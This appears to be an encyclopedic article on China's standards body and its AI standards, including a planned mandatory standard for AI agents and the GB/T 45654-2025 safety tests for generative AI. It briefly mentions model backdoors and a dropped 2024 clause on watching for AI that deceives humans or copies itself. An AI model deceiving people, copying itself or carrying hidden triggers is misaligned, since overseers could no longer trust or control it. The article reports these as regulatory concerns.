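# The Standardization Administration of China and China's national AI standards

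## The Standardization Administration of China and how a national standard is made

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC, 国家标准化管理委员会) is the government body that plans, numbers and publishes China's national standards. A standard is a written technical specification, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the checks a company should run on the data that trains a chatbot. Most of China's national standards are voluntary, but a minority are mandatory for everyone who makes, sells or imports the product. SAC's catalogue includes AI standards of both kinds, so the first thing to check about any Chinese AI standard is whether it is mandatory.

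The State Council, China's cabinet, founded SAC in 2001, the year China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), and placed it under the agency then in charge of quality inspection. A government reorganisation in 2018 abolished that agency and moved SAC's duties into the new State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which also polices competition, product quality and food safety. SAC is now, for practical purposes, part of SAMR, which still uses the SAC name to issue plans for standards, publish finished texts and represent China at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC.

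On 29 May 2026, SAC's administrator, Deng Zhiyong, opened a plenary of TC28, SAC's committee for information technology, and set it four priorities. SESEC, a project partly funded by the European Commission that follows Chinese standards for European industry, lists them in *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* (2026). They were stronger standards for AI, cloud computing and harmful content; closer links from research to application; early research in AI, brain-computer interfaces and model testing, with faster delivery of the resulting standards; and a leading role in international standards for AI and distributed systems, along with mutual recognition with the EU and Belt and Road countries. On 2 September 2026, the State Council appointed Liu Guiping head of SAMR, which is one level above SAC, and replaced one of SAMR's deputy heads, according to Xinhua's *China appoints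 new head of top market regulator* (2026). The announcement did not concern Deng's post.

### What the law makes binding

China's first Standardization Law, of 1988, allowed ministries and provinces to issue their own mandatory standards, which overlapped and sometimes conflicted. The legislature revised the law in November 2017. Since the revision took effect on 1 January 2018, only national standards can be mandatory, with some exceptions under other laws. The revision also gave legal standing to association standards, which industry bodies write for themselves. The law now sets out five tiers of standards: national, sector, local, association and enterprise.

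| Type of document | Usual prefix | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standard, mandatory | GB | The State Council, or a body acting on its authority | Binding on everyone |
| National standard, recommended | GB/T | SAC | Voluntary |
| National guidance document | GB/Z | SAC | Guidance only |
| Sector standard | A code for the sector, such as YD/T for telecoms | The ministry in charge | Voluntary |
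| Local standard | DB | Provincial and some city authorities | Voluntary |
| Association standard | T/ | Industry associations, societies and alliances | Voluntary, or by agreement among members |
| Enterprise standard | Q/ | A single company | The company answers for what it declares |

GB stands for *guobiao*, "national standard". The law allows mandatory standards only for protecting health, life and property, national security and the environment, and for meeting the basic needs of economic and social management, which is a broad category. Once a mandatory GB standard is in force, nobody may produce, sell, import or provide a product or service that does not meet it, and violators face penalties under the product quality and consumer protection laws. GB 45438-2025, the standard for labelling AI-generated content, is mandatory.

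The Standardization Law "encourages" companies to adopt GB/T standards but does not require them to. A GB/T can still become binding in other ways, for example when a contract or regulation refers to it, or when a company declares that its product complies. GB/Z documents carry less weight than GB/T standards. SAC uses them in fields where the technology is still too unsettled for a full standard, and they fall outside the law's five tiers.

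A subject can also move from a recommended standard (GB/T) to a mandatory one. SAC, whose short Chinese name is 国家标准委, commissioned 29 mandatory standards in order No. 41 of 27 June 2026 (国家标准委 2026). One of them, on the fitting of orthopaedic braces, will replace GB/T 44421-2024, a recommended standard about two years old. Companies may be wrong to assume that a new GB/T will stay optional.

An association needs no ministry's consent to issue a standard, and firms outside the association can disregard it. The standard may not, however, set requirements below those of a mandatory national standard on the same subject. For example, the China Software Industry Association (中国软件行业协会) published T/SIA 065-2025, *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent*, on 10 October 2025, and it took effect the same day.

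SAC has the most power over GB/T standards, for which it approves both the project and the final text. It has much less power over mandatory standards. The ministry responsible for the subject proposes the standard and organises the drafting, public comment and technical review, while SAC decides whether the project fits the purposes set out in the law, assigns the number and notifies the WTO. Ministries have full control over sector standards, and SAC only keeps them on file.

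The table attached to order No. 41 gives a rough idea of which agencies supply the content. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is in charge of 21 of the 29 projects, most of them on farm and woodworking machinery. The education ministry has three and the civil affairs ministry two. The tobacco administration, SAMR and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) have one each. The CAC is the main regulator of online content, data and generative AI.

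### The 2021 Outline and "China Standards 2035"

SAC has tried to change this distribution of power through "China Standards 2035", a research project it began in 2018 to work out a long-term national strategy for standards. The phrase has alarmed many people abroad. Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021), in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, describe the project as a continuation of reforms that started in 2014, when Beijing began to let organisations outside government write standards. Other ministries and local standards bureaus fiercely resisted the project's recommendations because they expected to lose their own standard-setting powers.

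The leadership eventually adopted the National Standardization Development Outline in October 2021. Its main domestic aim is for companies and associations to produce a larger share of standards. It also sets a target of developing national standards in under 18 months on average by 2025, and plans for new research institutes, certification centres and more than fifty "standards innovation bases". One of its few numerical targets, as Sheehan and colleagues describe it, is to align 85 percent of China's domestic standards with international ones. They advise against relying on that figure because officials have a lot of latitude in deciding what counts as an international standard and as alignment.

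Many foreign readers took the 2035 project, and then the Outline, as a plan for global dominance, and they had some grounds for this. Chinese participation in international standards bodies had been growing, and there were reports that Chinese delegates had to vote for proposals from Huawei, the telecoms company, whatever their technical merit. In the Outline, the leadership also called for common standards with Belt and Road countries, more dialogue with the BRICS and Asia-Pacific groupings, and a stronger push at ISO. The subsidies and prizes it promised for standards work could reward more such pressure on delegates. On this view, even the alignment target can look sinister. In the 1990s and early 2000s, China wrote standards that differed from international ones to keep foreign technology out, and a government that now wants convergence may intend the world to converge on Chinese standards.

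The dominance reading, though, fits the record of the 2035 project itself poorly. The fight was over which Chinese offices would keep the right to write standards, and SAC did not clearly win it. Sheehan and colleagues see the shift towards industry as mostly an admission that no government has enough engineers to write every standard a modern economy needs. They do not see it as a retreat by the state, which was tightening its control over technology companies at the same time and could use the companies' expertise to strengthen its own system. China does have ambitions abroad, which Deng restated for AI in May 2026, but they are one part of a domestic reform.

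The same paper raises a concern that matters more for AI. Chinese officials often set technical standards above current practice to force an industry to upgrade. In a field that changes quickly, a standard that comes too early can lock firms into technology that soon goes out of date.

### From proposal to entry into force

Companies, associations and individuals may propose a national standard, but for a mandatory standard a ministry must take up the proposal, consult the other relevant departments, and submit it to SAC with a justification. SAC's reviewers assess whether the standard is necessary and feasible, and SAC publishes the proposed project for comment before it decides.

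If SAC agrees, it adds the project to a plan and sends the plan to the ministries and technical committees. Each project has a plan number. In 20263116-Q-252, 2026 is the year, 3116 is a serial number, Q marks a mandatory standard (recommended ones have a T), and 252 is the code of the department in charge, here CAC. The plan also lists whether each standard is new or a revision, which standards it replaces, who will draft it and how many months they have. Only five of the 29 projects in order No. 41 are new standards. The deadlines range from eight months, for electric wheelchairs, to 18 months.

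A technical committee, a standing body of experts from companies, institutes, universities and government, usually handles the drafting. The law requires a committee for recommended standards, but for mandatory standards the ministry may entrust one or make other arrangements. The tobacco administration's standard on heated tobacco in order No. 41, for example, has no committee. The drafters are normally companies and state institutes with a stake in the subject, and they write both the text and a note explaining their choices.

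The draft then goes out for public comment, normally for at least 60 days. If a mandatory standard could affect trade, SAC also notifies the WTO so that foreign governments can object. The drafters then revise the text and submit it for technical review. In a committee vote, at least three quarters of the members must take part, at least two thirds of those voting must be in favour, and no more than a quarter may be against. A minority can therefore hold up a standard, which gives large companies on a committee a reason to attend.

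The last steps are approval, numbering and publication. SAC approves recommended standards, while mandatory ones need the authority of the State Council. A permanent number, made up of a prefix, serial number and year, replaces the plan number. GB 45438-2025, for example, is a mandatory standard from 2025. Mandatory standards generally take effect some months after publication to give firms time to adapt. The responsible bodies are supposed to review each standard at least every five years.

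### TC260

TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, is the most important committee for AI safety. SAC set it up in 2002 as the national committee for information security, and it took its present name around the start of 2024. Its secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state institute. As of April 2026, TC260 had published more than 400 national standards and was developing over 80 more, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

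TC260 does most of its work in standing groups. When it met in Zhuhai in the spring of 2026, it had groups for cryptography, authentication, security assessment, communications, security management, data security and emerging technologies. At that meeting it added Working Group 9, for AI, and a study group that follows international cybersecurity standards.

TC260 formally answers to SAC, but in practice it works at least as closely with CAC, which has coordinated the country's cybersecurity standards since a joint policy document of 2016. Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of CAC, was among the first speakers on the Zhuhai agenda that SESEC (2026) published. TC260 also states in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that it drew up the document under CAC's guidance.

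The timing of particular standards is the clearest evidence of the tie between CAC and TC260. In December 2025 CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate human companions, and TC260 began a mandatory standard to go with them. CAC issued the final rules in April 2026. SESEC reports that the drafters then had to rework the standard to match, with approval expected a year later. In cases like this, CAC decides what it wants and TC260 turns that into requirements a laboratory can test.

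TC260's secretariat also issues practice guides, technical documents that are faster to produce than national standards but lack their status. They need no plan from SAC and can serve as trial versions of a national standard. For example, CAC proposed a security label for internet-connected home cameras in November 2025. The secretariat released a draft practice guide in March 2026 as the basis for testing, and within weeks a TC260 working group had received a proposal for a national standard based on the guide.

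### A mandatory standard for AI agents

The first entry in order No. 41 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software instead of only answering questions. SAC gives its English title as "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application". Other translations differ, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "security" and "safety". CAC is the department in charge, and TC260 is the entrusted committee. The drafters are China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, CESI, and CNCERT, the national centre that coordinates responses to cyberattacks. They have 18 months, the longest deadline in the order. The agent standard is also the only one of the 29 standards for which SAC commissioned an English version, which suggests that SAC particularly wants foreigners to read it.

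CAC had brought the proposal to TC260's meeting in Zhuhai that spring. As SESEC describes it, the standard would cover applications on phones, computers and wearables, or in the cloud, that can use system functions or other tools to do what a user wants. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties, from design to maintenance. The planned provisions cover how an agent identifies itself, which system permissions and tools it may use, and what data it may collect. A human would have to be able to intervene in high-risk operations. Operators would keep logs, monitor the agent while it runs, block abnormal behaviour and be able to shut it down in an emergency.

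A companion proposal in TC260's data security group would require a check each time an agent retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory, to confirm that the step stays within what the user authorised. Two people might have to verify the action when an agent handles critical infrastructure or automated high-risk operations.

Participants in Zhuhai disagreed about whether the main standard should be mandatory. Some objected that "intelligent agent" had no settled definition. Others said the technology was immature and binding rules at this stage could hold back innovation. CAC, MIIT and the state planning commission have since addressed the first objection, at least formally, by defining an agent in a May 2026 policy document. Legal Daily's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026) quotes their definition: an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making,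 interaction and execution. The boundary is still vague. For example, a phone assistant that sets an alarm when asked calls on a system function, but it is unclear how much autonomy it would need before the standard applied.

The worry about immaturity is better founded, and Sheehan and colleagues had the same worry about premature standards in general. Zhao Jingwu, who wrote the Legal Daily commentary, accepts that the industry's technical approaches, business models and division of labour are not yet fixed. Zhao nevertheless treats agent security as a public matter, because an agent can scan for vulnerabilities and write phishing messages without tiring, while defenders still depend on human labour.

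*全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026), a telecoms industry newspaper article that Xinhua republished, makes the fullest case for acting now. It argues that the risk has moved from what a model writes to what it does, through leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misused tools and actions that drift from the user's intention. The standard is to cover agents offered to the public and give regulators a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing, while leaving "reasonable" room for innovation. The article calls it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security, but it also praises China Mobile's technical standing at some length, so its enthusiasm calls for some caution. Companies will care about the standard's intended use in market access.

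Other documents on agents have come out faster. In June 2026 China released seven national standards for connecting agents, mainly to make them interoperable. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) describes the standards as a common framework for how agents identify themselves, find each other, cooperate and call external tools. TC260 then drafted a practice guide on security in such interactions, and MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* notes that it resembles the mandatory project. The consultation on the guide closed on 12 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). If the camera standard is a precedent, parts of the guide may later appear in a higher-ranking document.

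The mandatory standard does not appear to have reached public comment by early December 2026. Its 18-month period ends in late December 2027. Approval and a transition period must still follow, so companies are unlikely to have to comply before 2028.

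## National plans for AI standards, the bodies that carry them out, and work abroad

SAC began to plan AI standards as a separate field in January 2018, half a year after the State Council published a plan for China to lead the world in several areas of AI by 2030. It set up a National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Group to plan and coordinate the work, and an expert advisory group. The announcement of the groups coincided with the release of CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018). About 30 universities, institutes and companies contributed to the 98-page paper, according to Synced's *AI China Industry Research* (2018). They included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Ant Financial and the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic.

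The white paper divided the field into five layers, from foundations up to applications, with safety and ethics applying to all of them, and marked 23 standards as urgent. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) notes that the white paper's appendix lists 200 published, unfinished or proposed standards. ISO and IEC were adopting 20 of these, but 19 concerned biometrics and one concerned robots, so China had almost no international presence in general AI standards at the time.

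Ding and colleagues found several motives behind China's AI standards effort. A company that gets its patented technology into a standard can collect royalties from everyone who follows the standard. Officials also felt that China had missed the chance to help write the rules of the internet and did not want the same to happen with AI. Good test methods for service robots or face recognition might also prevent accidents that turn the public against the technology.

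In July 2020, SAC issued the government's own plan, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* (2020), jointly with CAC, the state planning commission, the science ministry and MIIT. The five bodies aimed to settle the overall design and finish preliminary research on more than 20 key standards by 2021. By 2023, they aimed to have a platform for testing and verification and a first version of the whole system, covering data, algorithms, systems and services. They planned to start with ten fields, including manufacturing, finance, elder care and justice.

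The 2020 system has eight parts, lettered A to H:

- A: basics, such as terminology and testing
- B: supporting technology, such as big data and sensors
- C: chips and software platforms
- D: general techniques, such as machine learning
- E: specialised techniques, such as speech and computer vision
- F: products and services
- G: uses in 16 fields, from farming to courts and gaming
- H: security and ethics

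Part H applies to all the other parts, so in principle a standard for medical AI falls under both G and H. But the plans for H were fairly modest. They dealt mostly with data security, privacy and reliable algorithms, and the products they singled out were smart door locks, smart speakers, risk control and customer service. A few lines covered ethics in healthcare, transport and emergency rescue.

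CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021) followed a year later. It added an analysis of the industry from chips to applications, the internationally accepted models of an AI system's life cycle, a survey of standards bodies in China and abroad, and recommendations. It also expanded the 2020 Guidelines into a detailed list of 215 standards. That total includes standards that were only planned or under study as well as those already in use, a problem that later Chinese totals often share.

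### The 2024 Guidelines and their targets

Large language models soon made the 2020 plan look dated. Its replacement, MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), also changed who was in charge. MIIT had been listed last among the issuing bodies in 2020, but in June 2024 it swapped places with SAC, which had been first. CAC and the planning commission were listed between them, and the science ministry was no longer included.

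The new system has seven areas: basics; support (data, chips and computing centres); key technologies; products and services; "new-style industrialization" (mostly AI in factories); other industry uses; and safety and governance. Under key technologies, the drafters added large models, agents and embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines), and dropped quantum and brain-inspired computing. Safety and governance now covers the whole life cycle of a system, including labels on AI-generated content, safety testing and ethics reviews. Its stated purpose is to provide safety and security for the industry's development.

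MIIT and its partners set three numerical targets for 2026. China was to produce more than 50 new national and sector standards, help write at least 20 international ones, and get more than 1,000 companies to publicise and apply standards.

The first two targets look easy to meet. In August 2026, Xin Guobin, a vice minister of MIIT, said there were nearly 200 "key standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The count has no stated starting date, so it is unclear how many of the standards are new since 2024. For international work, SAMR reported in November 2026 that China leads 78 standards, which is a stricter test than taking part. The target for companies is harder to check. MIIT's AI committee has more than 800 member organisations, but members do not necessarily apply its standards.

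Adding these counts together could count some standards twice. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) gives another total: 344 standards in the national AI system in December 2025, of which 136 were national standards and 208 were sector standards. This total comes from a planning list that had grown by 64 in about half a year. Xin did not divide the 200 by tier or issuing body, so the two figures probably overlap a good deal. The international count can also overlap with the domestic ones. For example, a benchmark for embodied AI is both a Chinese sector standard and a project at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms.

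### Two committees and two institutes

Two committees write most of the general standards. TC28/SC42, the AI subcommittee of SAC's information technology committee, is the Chinese counterpart of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. MIIT/TC1 is the industry ministry's AI committee. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, is prominent in MIIT/TC1.

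| | TC28/SC42 | MIIT/TC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | March 2020 | December 2024 |
| Parent body | SAC, through TC28 | MIIT |
| Leading institute | CESI | CAICT |
| Main output | National standards and guidance documents | Sector standards |
| Size, December 2025 | 12 working groups met, over 400 people attended | 8 working groups, over 800 member organisations |
| Progress | More than 80 national and sector standards by July 2025 | 88 standards past working-group review by December 2025 |

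The two committees' progress figures are not comparable, because most of MIIT/TC1's 88 standards still needed approval and TC28/SC42 had started five years earlier. SESEC, which followed both committees' meetings in December 2025, thought MIIT/TC1 clearly wanted to lead and said the two might compete.

TC28/SC42 and MIIT/TC1 overlap in their work on embodied AI. TC28/SC42 is building an evaluation system out of five standards, which cover trustworthiness, a six-level scale, model performance and data. MIIT/TC1 has its own benchmark, which it took to the ITU, so a robot maker could end up with two sets of tests for the same machine.

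A contest between ministries seems less likely, because CESI and CAICT both belong to MIIT. An MIIT official gave a keynote at TC28/SC42's meeting that December. SESEC's *Report on the Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that the subcommittee also helped MIIT revise the national Guidelines. Any rivalry is probably between the two institutes over who writes and runs the tests.

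CAICT already does both under the label "Trustworthy AI". Its AI institute used the embodied AI benchmark, and a laboratory built for such tests, to run a first round of evaluations, which six companies completed. The round covered nine real-world scenarios and seven types of robot body. Despite the label, such a benchmark mainly measures a robot's performance, and a good result does not prove that the robot is safe. The tests are voluntary. Companies take them largely because a result from a state institute helps with customers, and this gives CAICT influence that the legal rank of a sector standard would not.

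Both committees put industrial policy well ahead of safety. At TC28/SC42's meeting, Yang Lei of CESI said that Chinese AI had long depended on foreign chips, models and test methods, but was moving to a "closed loop" in which Chinese suppliers provide everything. Much of the subcommittee's work serves that goal, such as guidance documents that let different Chinese chips work together.

### Companies as drafters

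Companies do much of the drafting. CESI led more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and Inspur's business software arm, on the 2026 series on connecting AI agents, according to 马 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud lead the drafting of the Enterprise Intelligence Maturity Assessment Model, a planned national standard that rates companies' progress in adopting AI. Alibaba Cloud's staff are also the main drafters of a proposed national standard on generative AI risks. Ant, the payments company linked to Alibaba, contributed to the 2018 and 2021 white papers.

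These companies build the systems, and few outsiders know in detail how an agent fails or what a test costs to run. Inspur tested the draft agent standards in its own business, which is a good way to find clauses that do not work.

But a company that drafts a standard can write it to suit its own products. Inspur's representative told 马 that the firm had turned its experience in agent design and security into clauses of the standard, so Inspur's products presumably now fit those clauses well. The maturity model is more worrying. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, which sell AI and cloud services, are helping to decide what a company must have in place to earn a high rating, and SESEC expects the model to become an important benchmark for companies' market position.

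The rules for committee votes and public comment limit this somewhat, though rival firms are better placed to use them than customers or the public. In 2018, Ding and colleagues noted that the white paper's contributors included no major civil society groups like those leading similar discussions in the United States. Only a few foreign companies take part. Siemens was the only one to help draft the first two parts (general requirements and evaluation) of GB/T 45288, the 2025 national standard on large models.

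### The general standards

The least controversial standards define terms, as GB/T 41867-2022 does for AI, so that later standards can use them consistently. Management standards require more of a company. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should run its AI work, with a policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments and regular improvement. China adopted it unchanged as GB/T 45081-2024. An auditor can certify that a company meets the standard, but the certificate covers the company's procedures and does not limit what a model may do.

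China sometimes adds its own material to international standards. GB/T 46347-2025, on assessing a company's ability to manage AI risks, follows ISO/IEC 23894 in describing the risk management process, but the drafters added their own model, with risk levels, risk elements and a numerical method for rating a product. The model closely resembles a risk assessment standard that CESI described in the 2021 white paper, when an industry association had a similar project under study.

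TC28/SC42 also produces guidance documents, including GB/Z 185-2026, the series on connecting agents that China released in June 2026. The series probably has seven documents. SAMR announced seven, according to *7 National Standards from the “Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection” Series Published* (2026), and the list of drafts also has seven, but 马 gives the number as eight. News reports often call these documents "national standards", but the GB/Z prefix means they are guidance only.

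GB/Z 177, also from 2026, is a series on grading AI devices. As planned in late 2025, it had nine parts: a reference framework, general requirements, and criteria for phones, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. CESI's officials wanted it because any manufacturer could call a product "intelligent" and buyers had no way to compare the claims. A grade helps buyers compare how capable devices are, but it does not show whether a device is safe.

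Experts at the December 2025 meeting told SESEC that both series, which are currently guidance, could become recommended or even mandatory standards. The agent series would first go through a trial in real use.

### China in the international committees

The international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, but China had wanted more than to host it. Ding and colleagues report that the secretariat was hotly contested and went to the American National Standards Institute. The meeting was a kind of consolation for Beijing, and Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, became chair.

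By December 2025, Chinese experts chaired two of the committee's five working groups, on data and on computational approaches. They had led six published documents and were leading five more in progress. According to China National Radio's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), SAMR counts nearly 400 Chinese experts across AI work in ISO and IEC, with 155 registrations in SC 42 that cover every working group.

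In November 2026 SAMR announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are general standards on subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and 15 Chinese technical bodies share the work on them. The 78 include unfinished projects. For example, a standard on running smart cities has only been approved as a project, while the first part of a series on predicting when industrial machines need maintenance has been published.

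SAMR highlighted a proposed guideline on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with corrupted data. It called this the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. China is drafting the guideline with several other countries as ISO/IEC TS 25568, a technical specification (TS), which ranks below a full international standard.

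Alibaba Cloud staff work on both this international text and the proposed national standard on the same subject. They told the subcommittee that they would borrow the international framework, but that its technical content was unlikely to apply directly in China. They expected to change so much that the result would not count as an adoption. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national version first. So China does not plan to follow the international text at home, even though it leads the work on it. This should worry anyone who hopes that shared standards will bring shared practice.

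Foreign observers mostly worry that China will have too much influence. Ding and colleagues feared in 2018 that Chinese success in SC 42 could shift AI governance towards government-driven organisations and weaken independent voices. A large delegation can have a lot of influence in a committee where many countries send few people, because whoever brings a draft usually shapes the discussion. The chair of a working group also has some say over what it takes up and when.

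However, the voting rules make outright control by China very difficult. Each full member country has one vote, no matter how many experts it registers. A new project needs the support of two thirds of the members voting, and several countries must commit experts to it. A finished international standard also needs two thirds, with no more than a quarter of the votes against. SC 42 had 19 full members in 2018, including the United States, Canada, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and China cannot get a text approved without persuading many of them. SAMR's 78 standards are also a small share of the field. MIIT/TC1's database holds more than 840 international AI standards, though it may define them differently.

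Some Chinese-led work has clearly gained acceptance abroad. SAMR announced that the EU had adopted an international standard on AI data quality whose drafting China led, according to Beijing News's *市场监管总局：我国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳* (2026). The standard is probably ISO/IEC 5259-4, which describes a process for managing the quality of training data, and it hardly seems a threat. China has real influence over which subjects come up in the committee and who writes the first draft, but fears that it controls the committee are misplaced.

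China can promote its national standards directly to developing countries without a committee vote. SAMR has published 15 national AI standards in foreign languages, including English and Khmer, the language of Cambodia, and plans to promote 78 national standards abroad, a different set from the 78 international ones. TC28/SC42 also planned closer ties with the BRICS countries for 2026, partly to create openings for Chinese products. A government with few AI engineers may welcome a finished standard in its own language, especially if it is already buying Chinese equipment built to that standard. In such countries, Chinese standards may spread more through purchases of Chinese equipment than through SC 42's decisions.

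## What the standards for generative AI and driving systems require, and how they bind

TC260 was writing standards for AI before chatbots became popular. GB/T 41819-2022 covers face recognition data, including how organisations should collect, store and use it. GB/T 42888-2023 sets security requirements for machine learning algorithms and a procedure for assessing them. Both are recommended standards from the older field of information security, where the main worries are leaked data and tampered systems. With generative AI, the committee also had to judge what a system writes.

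The legal duties come from three main sets of rules that CAC issued with other ministries. According to 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and those on "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic text, sound and images, in January 2023. The Interim Measures for generative AI followed in August 2023. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, finds that control of information is a central goal of all three. Much of their language is very general. For example, deep synthesis content must "adhere to the correct political direction", a requirement too vague for engineers to test a model against.

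CAC's draft of the generative AI rules required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan thought chatbots might never manage. The final Measures are much less strict. Under Article 17, a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes GB/T 45654-2025 as the source of concrete criteria for that assessment. For example, Article 4 of the Measures requires providers to uphold core socialist values and avoid discrimination, and the standard turns this into 17 types of risk, each with a minimum number of test questions.

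### The basic requirements for generative AI

The standard for generative AI services began as TC260-003, a technical document, which ranks below a national standard. TC260 released it in February 2024 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR)'s *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which uses the earlier document's title as its subtitle. SAMR and SAC issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November.

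Both versions list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or promoting terrorism, pornography or harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last two, which apply to sensitive services such as medical or financial information, are answers that are badly wrong and answers that contain no gross error but are still useless.

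| Check | Threshold in GB/T 45654-2025 | Place in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content, before and after collection | Main text |
| Training data, manual sample | At least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video), of which 96% must be clean | Reference appendix |
| Training data, automated sample | At least 10% of each type, of which 98% must be clean | Reference appendix |
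| Keyword list | At least 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates | Reference appendix |
| Questions that test outputs | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks, with monthly updates | Reference appendix |
| Safe outputs | At least 90% | Main text; the sample of 1,000 questions is in the appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500; the model must refuse 95% of a sample of 300 | Reference appendix |
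| Questions the model should answer | At least 500; the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 | Reference appendix |

The safety test's 90% pass rate is stricter than it looks because it applies to what the model produces before any further processing. A provider cannot use an output filter to reach it, though a filter can still catch some of the remaining bad answers before users see them.

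The limit on excessive refusals is more unusual. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, so a provider cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question. The chatbot has to answer while avoiding all 31 risks, including harm to the "national image". This is harder than refusing, and it gives the state more influence over what users read.

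The main weakness of the tests is that providers write their own questions. The minimum numbers for each risk add up to only 1,130 of the 2,000 output questions, and the provider chooses the subjects of the rest. Two companies with the same score may have taken tests of very different difficulty. The samples are also so small that a model with a true refusal rate of 94%, just below the required rate, would pass a test of 300 forbidden questions about one time in four.

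The numbers hardly changed between TC260-003 in 2024 and the final standard in 2025, but fewer of them are now requirements. TC260-003 required all the sampling tests and pass rates. The final standard includes only the 5% and 90% limits in its main text and puts the other figures in an appendix "for reference". The manual check of 4,000 items used to apply to the training data as a whole and now applies to each type of data. The 2024 text required providers to act against users who entered illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day, while providers now set and announce their own limits. The final standard also adds checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and a section on models that run on phones and other devices.

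The final text also omits the 2024 text's security check on the supply of chips, its ban on training with information that China blocks, and its instruction that providers watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help make weapons. Providers that build on another company's foundation model no longer have to choose one that the authorities have on file, though the resulting service may still need its own filing. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, considered the removal of this foundation model rule the most significant deletion when it compared the draft national standard with TC260-003.

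### A chatbot provider prepares its filing

Suppose a Beijing company wants to launch a public chatbot that produces text and images in Chinese and English. Because the company trained the model itself, it needs a full filing. If the chatbot only called another company's filed model, the company could use a simpler procedure and register with the local cyberspace office.

The company starts with the data. Before collecting from a website, it checks a random sample. It finds that 7% of the posts on one forum contain illegal or unhealthy content, so it drops the forum. It repeats the check on what it has collected from the other sources and filters everything. Staff then examine 4,000 texts and 4,000 images, and at least 3,840 of each must be clean. Software checks a tenth of the data of each type. The company also gathers licences for open-source datasets, contracts for data it bought, and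 proof of consent for personal information.

Next, the company writes the question banks, which must cover both languages and both types of output. It puts 1,000 questions to the model and has people judge the answers, then runs another sample through automated checks. Each sample may contain up to 100 bad answers. The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer. If it refuses 40 of the questions it should answer, many of them about history, the company has to retrain it and test again.

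TC260's 2024 document required companies to mark each provision in the assessment report as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and to attach evidence. If a company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal part all had to sign. The 2025 standard leaves out these instructions, so companies have to follow whatever format the authorities use at the time.

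Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies one-on-one, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Once a chatbot is online, the company must display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. CAC (国家网信办) repeated this requirement in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

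### Training data and annotation

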